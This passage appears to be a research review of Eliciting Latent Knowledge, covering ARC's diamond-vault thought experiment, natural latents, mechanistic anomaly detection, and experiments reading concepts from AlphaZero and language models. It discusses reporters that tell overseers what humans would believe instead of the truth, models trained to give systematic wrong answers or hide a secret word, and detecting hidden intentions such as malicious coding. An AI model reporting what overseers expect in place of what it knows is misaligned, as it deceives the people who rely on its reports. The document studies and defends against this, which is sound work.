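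Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that small changes in the world should not produce large changes in the answers. Suppose a robber takes 1 second to put a screen in front of the camera, then halves that time with each new attempt. By the tenth attempt he takes about two thousandths of a second, and the screen goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts but reports that all is well on the tenth, although the ninth and tenth are almost the same. The proposal needs a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the change in the predictor's state, but it fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes the state even though the new sentence describes a very different world.

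Three other entries, one of them by Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, applied the preference for simplicity in stages. Developers would train a series of increasingly capable predictors and require each reporter to be a small modification of the previous one. The first predictor would be so simple that translating it was easier than simulating a person, and from then on, updating the translator should always be easier than replacing it. This fails if a predictor acquires a second, unrelated way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, a predictor that tracked individual cells might begin to track gliders as well. The translator would then need an entirely new dictionary at once, and simulating a person could be the smaller modification.

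Nearly all the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, so the extra trick that defeats a given proposal adds little complexity or computation by comparison. If translation is the simpler task in real networks, many of the proposals might work, and so might ARC's original penalties. Neither the report nor the contest included measurements of this in a trained network.

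### Concepts that any model must share

Wentworth and Lorell approach naturalness by looking for a property that would make a concept translatable into any other model that meets certain conditions, so that the translation wouldn't depend on a well-chosen penalty.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same two observations. The observations might be two batches of die rolls, or measurements from two parts of a container of gas. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions that a latent variable might meet:

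- *Mediation*: the latent variable accounts for everything that the two observations have in common. Once someone knows how a die is weighted, the first batch of rolls says nothing more about the second.
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to determine the latent variable. Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle's frame may be enough to tell its color.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Either part of the gas is enough to determine the temperature almost exactly, and once the temperature is known, the positions of the molecules in one part give almost no information about those in the other.

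The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the two observations and that each of them uses a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short. If Alice's latent variable is natural, each observation determines it, so it is part of what the observations have in common. Bob's latent variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use the first observation itself as his latent variable, because the two observations are independent given the first. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so the first observation must determine her latent variable. The same argument applies to the second observation, so her latent variable satisfies redundancy.

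If Alice is a person and Bob is a predictor, the theorem gives a condition under which a direct translator exists. Christiano and colleagues had only an intuition that the translating functions should exist. The theorem shows that they must exist for every natural latent, however strange the predictor's model is.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's exact bias has an uncertainty about the first result of at most about 0.12 bits.

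### Natural latents in the vault

The theorem helps less when a camera's lens is covered. Suppose the four-node vault has a second camera, and a robber who tampers with one always puts a photograph over both. Then either both pictures show a diamond or neither does. The natural latent is *what the pictures show*, because each picture determines it and, once it is known, neither picture adds information about the other.

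"The diamond is present" fails both conditions. When a picture shows a diamond, there is still a 1 in 24 chance that the diamond is gone. Someone who already knows that it is gone can still infer what one picture shows from the other, because both depend on whether the robber tampered. The theorem therefore guarantees that the appearance of a diamond, rather than its presence, can be translated, and the appearance is what a human simulator reports.

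Replacing the second camera with a guard who looks into the room and never makes a mistake helps only partly. "The diamond is present" now satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because the remaining camera's picture leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.24 bits about the diamond, compared with 0.40 bits for someone who has seen nothing. The theorem's limit on the translation error is twice 0.24, or 0.48 bits, which is more than the uncertainty without any translation. A diamond that left reliable traces on many instruments would come much closer to satisfying redundancy. Most diamonds in most rooms probably do leave such traces, but ELK is about cases where somebody has interfered with them.

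The assumption that Alice and Bob agree on the observations can also fail. In the memory example, the predictor gave a reassuring video a 50 percent probability, while people gave it 2 percent. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only on the two chosen observations, so researchers could look for others on which a person and a predictor agree. But a predictor is useful largely because it forecasts things that people can't.

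Finally, the theorem proves that a function exists but doesn't show how long or complicated it is. In the Game of Life, a correct translation existed at every size, yet the human simulator still became simpler than the correct translation. Wentworth and Lorell do offer a reason to think the translation could be simple. A natural latent contains the least information that can account for what two observations have in common, so a system that has to predict one from the other, and can pass only limited information between them, should tend to represent it. If so, a translator could read it off. They present this as an intuition and don't prove it. They also say that natural latents don't always exist, and that two agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

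### The usual reason for a picture

One of Christiano and colleagues' favorite approaches in 2021 was to ask *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. A direct translator's answers might be consistent because of something in the predictor, such as a strong connection between two neurons that represent the diamond's presence at those times. A human simulator would give consistent answers because it searches for stories that people find coherent. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they couldn't say what a "reason" for consistency was.

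In November 2022, Christiano developed this into a different strategy, one without a reporter, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers collect cases in which the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond and the diamond is there. They then look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and typical inputs, of why it forecasts this specific pattern of pixels, which stays the same over time and matches across several cameras. When the predictor forecasts such a picture for a new plan, the developers check whether the same explanation applies and reject the plan if it doesn't.

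Suppose the usual explanation for the diamond appearing on camera is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because he copied the stone's appearance, and the usual explanation no longer holds. Christiano argues that it would fail even for a perfect replica, because the atoms normally stay in place under small disturbances, whereas here a large disturbance happened to restore the arrangement. He suggests that if a robber did something that left the diamond on camera for the usual reason, people could define this as not stealing it, without having to find the variable that means "diamond".

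Let *f*(*x*) be a number computed from the model's output on input *x*, such as how confidently it predicts a picture of the diamond. Developers know the average of *f* on the trusted cases. For a new input, they ask how much the usual mechanisms contribute to the difference between *f*(*x*) and this average. This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, because a model can process an unusual input in the usual way or an ordinary-looking one in a new way.

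One of Christiano's test problems is again set in the Game of Life. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart along a diagonal, and a glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps, takes 200 steps to travel between them. In every training case where the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed over both. The detector should flag cases where two separate gliders happen to produce the same readings. He expected this to be easy for a reporter trained on labels, since simulating a human has no advantage here. Detecting the difference from the model's mechanism alone is harder.

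The strategy still requires a decision about how broad "the usual reason" should be. An explanation as broad as "light in the pattern of a diamond reaches the camera" also covers a photograph placed over the lens, while one that mentions the lamp in the vault would raise an alarm whenever somebody changed the bulb. Developers face a similar choice about what "diamond" should cover. A plan that guards the diamond in a new and better way might also keep it on camera for an unusual reason. Vaniver commented on the Alignment Forum copy of the post that the typical important case looks more like wanting to do things for unusual reasons.

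### Where anomaly detection stands

ARC divided the work into three problems: defining what counts as an explanation, using explanations to detect anomalies, and finding explanations for real models. Christiano thought there was a good chance that the third was impossible. To work on the first, ARC has studied heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proof, typically by assuming that two things are independent until someone points out a connection.

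Researchers have also tried simpler detectors that don't need a theory of explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many of them on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. The detectors use a model's internal features to flag inputs that it processes differently from those in a trusted set. They did this well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task, and the method isn't ready for high-stakes use. These detectors look for statistical differences inside the model, so they don't test whether ARC's stricter kind of explanation would work better.

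Work on mechanistic anomaly detection has slowed at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who spent a little more than a year there explains why he became skeptical of its plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by a current researcher, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda and says it is mostly on hold. According to the overview, nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although many of the author's colleagues remain optimistic.

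ARC now focuses on using a network's weights to estimate its average behavior, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is low enough. It also wants to watch networks during training and record each new structure as it forms, because a finished network could be too obfuscated to analyze.

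This plan still needs a precise function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, as good or bad. The overview's author calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. If the function scores states of the world, someone will again have to specify what "the diamond is in the room" refers to.

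## What experiments on trained models show about translation

How hard it is to train a direct translator depends on what trained networks are like inside. In ARC's worst case, the predictor has no simple counterpart of "diamond", or simulating a person is easier than translating. Researchers have since looked for unfamiliar concepts in a chess program and in language models. They have also tested whether a system trained to read a model's internals recovers what the model represents.

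### Chess concepts that grandmasters missed

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Nothing in its training pushed it toward the concepts that chess players use, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and the representations the network developed during training. This is evidence that machines and people converge on similar concepts, at least when they play the same game.

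Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what AlphaZero had learned beyond that. They treat a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which are the numbers a layer computes for a given position. To find candidates without human labels, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search. They then looked for a vector *v*, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

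*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every step *t*,

where *z*⁺(*t*) and *z*⁻(*t*) are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and the worse one. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

Many such vectors fit only one position or stand for something players already know, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- *Teachability*: they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions that exemplify the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the others. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
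- *Novelty*: they checked whether they could reconstruct the vector better from the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told which concept a puzzle belonged to. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

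The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their counts of eight gains, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The study also had no comparison group, and the grandmasters may have improved partly because AlphaZero's solutions led them to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call the result a proof of concept.

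In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without it, White would be lost. Players know each of these ideas separately but would not normally combine them here. The method does not produce a verbal description of the concept, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture it.

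A direct translator gets into trouble when people have a concept that the machine lacks. Schut and colleagues searched for the reverse, concepts that the machine has and people lack. These don't make translation fail, since a program with extra concepts about bishops can still represent whether the queen is under attack. They matter to ELK because a plan can work through something that observers don't understand, like the fact about transistors in ARC's example. In Schut and colleagues' study, some of the best players in the world missed AlphaZero's move in three puzzles out of four before they saw the solutions.

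The study involved no reporter, so it supports neither the direct translator nor the human simulator. It taught people instead, and they could check what they had learned against AlphaZero's moves. The filters also limit what the study can show about ontology mismatch. They would remove any concept too strange for another network to learn from examples, so no grandmaster would have seen it. A concept that people know but seldom use in their games could also pass as new.

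### What a language model is ready to say

A language model represents text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of activations, which every layer updates. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of these representations a model could put into words. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a tool they call the Jacobian lens:

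1. They calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones.
2. They averaged this effect over 1,000 samples of text.
3. They converted the average into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

A high score means that the activations make the model more likely to say that token at some point, even if it doesn't say it in the current text. For example, to answer how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the model has to think of a spider. "Spider" gets a high score in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

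Nobody trains the lens on human answers, so the usual pressure to simulate a human is absent. In this example, the lens recovers a step in the model's reasoning, as a direct translator would, and anyone who knows about spiders can check that step. But the lens measures what the model is disposed to say, so if a model were disposed to repeat what people believe, the lens would give their belief a high score whether or not it was true.

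Most of the activity in the model lies outside the part the lens can read. This readable, or verbalizable, part typically combines no more than 25 token directions at a time, and it never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Variance measures how much the activations vary, so this doesn't mean that 90 percent of the model's concepts have no name. Still, the verbalizable part has a disproportionate influence on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of concepts into a verbalizable part, with 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped part of its representation for the matching part of a different one. Swapping only the verbalizable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent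 when they swapped only the remainder.

Two further experiments show what a model can do with information it isn't reporting. In the first, the model read passages in Spanish and other languages, and Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another, such as French. The model then answered "French" when asked what language a Spanish passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still detected a French sentence in the middle of the Spanish. The results were similar for all eight passages.

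In the second experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its own lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

Content that isn't verbalizable in this sense therefore need not be alien. The language of a passage and the length of a line are ordinary human concepts, and the model could name both when asked, but it used a different representation for writing than for reporting. In the Spanish example, a reporter that read only the verbalizable part would have answered "French" while the model was writing Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues produced this conflict artificially, and people could see at once which answer was wrong. If the conflict involved a fact about the vault that people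 couldn't check, they wouldn't notice the error.

The experiments leave open whether language models also have concepts that people lack. The lens can only output tokens from the vocabulary, so it might render an unfamiliar concept as a jumble of words or miss it completely. Gurnee and colleagues find some readings they can't interpret. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts with no one-token name, or real content they failed to recognize.

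They suggest using the lens to look for hidden intentions, since it showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code. They don't claim this would be enough. According to Anthropic, the verbalizable part plays no role in most of what a model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts, and a harmful habit might become just as automatic.

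### Alice's answers and Bob's

ARC's reporter learns from labels, so a closer test is to train a reader on labels and see what it has learned. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) did this with models that give two kinds of answer. Eight language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, were each fine-tuned on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, one set at a time, which made 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so he accepts 34 + 25 = 69 and rejects 59.

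The reader is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight and adds up the results. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt and the correct answers as labels. A probe could fit these labels by finding either the correct answer or what the model was about to say. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter of the questions with Bob in the prompt, where the correct answer differs from the model's answer.

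Each probe's score is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true case a higher value than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained to give Alice's scored 0.87. The best method that used only Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method closed 89 percent of the gap.

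In the middle layers, probes usually tracked the correct answer, as a direct translator would. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output and so gave Bob's answer, as a human simulator would if Bob were the human. Mallen and colleagues could choose a suitable layer without using any of Bob's questions, by taking the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best probe did.

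In these experiments, the correct answer was easy to extract. A probe has one weight per activation in its layer, a few thousand at most in these models, which is far too few to simulate a person from scratch. It can imitate Bob only if the network has already computed his answer, which the model does in its later layers because it has to output that answer. Probes that report the correct answer and probes that imitate Bob are equally small, so penalizing complexity would not have separated them.

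Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, and most of the fine-tuning changed the models only lightly. When the questions were worded in many different ways, average recovery for one model fell from 63 to 41 percent, but ending every prompt with the same question brought it back to 61 percent. Recovery was better, however, in the more capable models.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that needs almost no labels. It searches for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Its main advantage should be that developers could, in principle, train such a probe on questions that nobody can answer. The probe recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Consistency was therefore not enough to pick out the truth, as ARC had suspected for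 other reasons.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both with black-box methods and with tools that read the model's activations, including a simpler predecessor of the Jacobian lens. This is further evidence that translation can work, but the secret was an ordinary word that the experimenters already knew.

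### Readers that answer in words

A probe outputs a number for one fixed question, while ARC's reporter takes any question in ordinary language. The reporter's nearest real counterpart is a language model that reads another model's activations and describes them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) names two examples, LatentQA and Activation Oracles. It instead trains an extra persona inside the model itself, with direct access to the model's states.

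In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether such readers reveal anything that people couldn't learn from the text the first model was processing. They tested a reader trained on LatentQA's data and Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a copy of the first model without training it further. They began with questions from earlier work on these methods. For example, the first model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency.

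An ordinary copy of the model, given the text but no activations, answered the same questions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this copy and the LatentQA reader both got 64 percent right on average, while Patchscopes got 38 percent. With a similar model from Mistral, the copy got 68 percent and the LatentQA reader got 61. These questions therefore can't show whether a reader extracts anything from the activations besides the text.

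A reader that never sees the text could still reconstruct it, as ARC's reporter could reconstruct the video. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to turn activations back into text and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model, which again got 64 percent right on average. This doesn't prove that the LatentQA reader also reconstructs the text, but its score is not evidence against that.

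Li and colleagues then wrote biographies of imaginary people, with details such as country and favorite food, and trained the target model on them. In one version the details suited the person's name, in a second they were shuffled, and in a third both the people and the details were pure fantasy. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the six kinds of question.

| What the target model has learned | What the reader has learned | LatentQA reader | Patchscopes |
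|---|---|---|---|
| Details that suit the names | Only what usually goes with such names | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled details | Only what usually goes with such names | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fantasy details | Nothing about them | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fantasy details | The same kind of fantasy details | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about them | Fantasy details | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The readers did fairly well when they could guess from the name and badly otherwise. When the details were shuffled, the readers' answers fitted the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. The zeros come from a severe test, in which the reader could succeed only by producing made-up answers it had never encountered. This is a small-scale ontology mismatch between two networks.

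In the last row, a faithful reader would have found nothing to report. Some of the correct answers in that row may be luck, since each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets credit if any of its several outputs is right. But both readers scored about as well when the target knew nothing as when it had learned the details, so their scores in the fourth row are not evidence that they read anything from the target. A linear probe trained on the target's activations got only about 25 percent right, so the information may also have been hard to extract.

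Reading across model families worked even worse. When the Mistral model was trained to read Llama's activations, it averaged about 8 percent on the original questions, compared with 64 percent when Llama read its own. De Blanc had hoped to match two models of the same world by their structure. Here training didn't produce a usable match between two networks that had both learned from human text, at least with the one layer Li and colleagues tried.

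These readers substitute their own knowledge for the target's, whereas a human simulator in ARC's sense predicts a person's. The procedure is similar, though, in that both work out what the target observed and then answer from a separate model of the world. The experimenters could detect the substitution because they had written the biographies and knew what each network had learned. Li and colleagues used small models and mostly question-answering tasks, and they still consider the approach promising. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that free-text descriptions of activations may include things that aren't in the activations.

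### Questions without an answer key

All these tests use questions whose answers the experimenters know. Mallen and colleagues explain that there is no way to measure progress on questions that even experts can't answer. They imitate such questions by holding back labels they have, training the probe on easy sums and testing it on hard ones.

Checking a probe's answers to hard sums against an answer key can rule out some simulators. A probe that had learned to imitate someone who can do only easy sums would get the hard ones wrong. The check can't rule out a reporter that imitates the experimenters, because its answers would all match their key.

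If a reporter answered 10,000 randomly chosen checkable questions without a mistake, its error rate on questions of that kind would very probably be below 0.03 percent. But this limit wouldn't apply to tampering that nobody is able to detect, because the sample can't include it. Asking more checkable questions therefore can't rule out the worst case that Christiano and colleagues describe.

ARC's worst-case counterexamples only have to be possible, so they don't show that a reporter is likely to fail. To conclude that, one would also have to show that translation is usually harder than simulation in real networks, and that training usually finds the easier of the two.

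The evidence on the first point is mildly encouraging. AlphaZero formed many human concepts without human examples, and in the quirky models a few thousand weights were enough to read off the correct answer. However, simulation can take equally few weights if the network already computes what a person would say, and training on human text encourages a model to do that. On the second point, Li and colleagues' readers apparently took a shortcut even though nobody had designed a worst case for them. None of this is enough to predict what would happen in the vault, because the readers and probes worked on fairly small language models, and AlphaZero, the one clearly superhuman system here, only plays board games.

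Li and colleagues suggest a test that requires only a record of the target's answers, so the experimenters don't need to know the truth. They would collect questions that the target and the reader answer differently when each sees only the text, then give the reader the target's activations and check whether its answers move toward the target's. A reader that passed would be getting information from the activations, but that information might be the answer the target is about to give instead of what it believes, as with the late-layer probes that gave Bob's answers.
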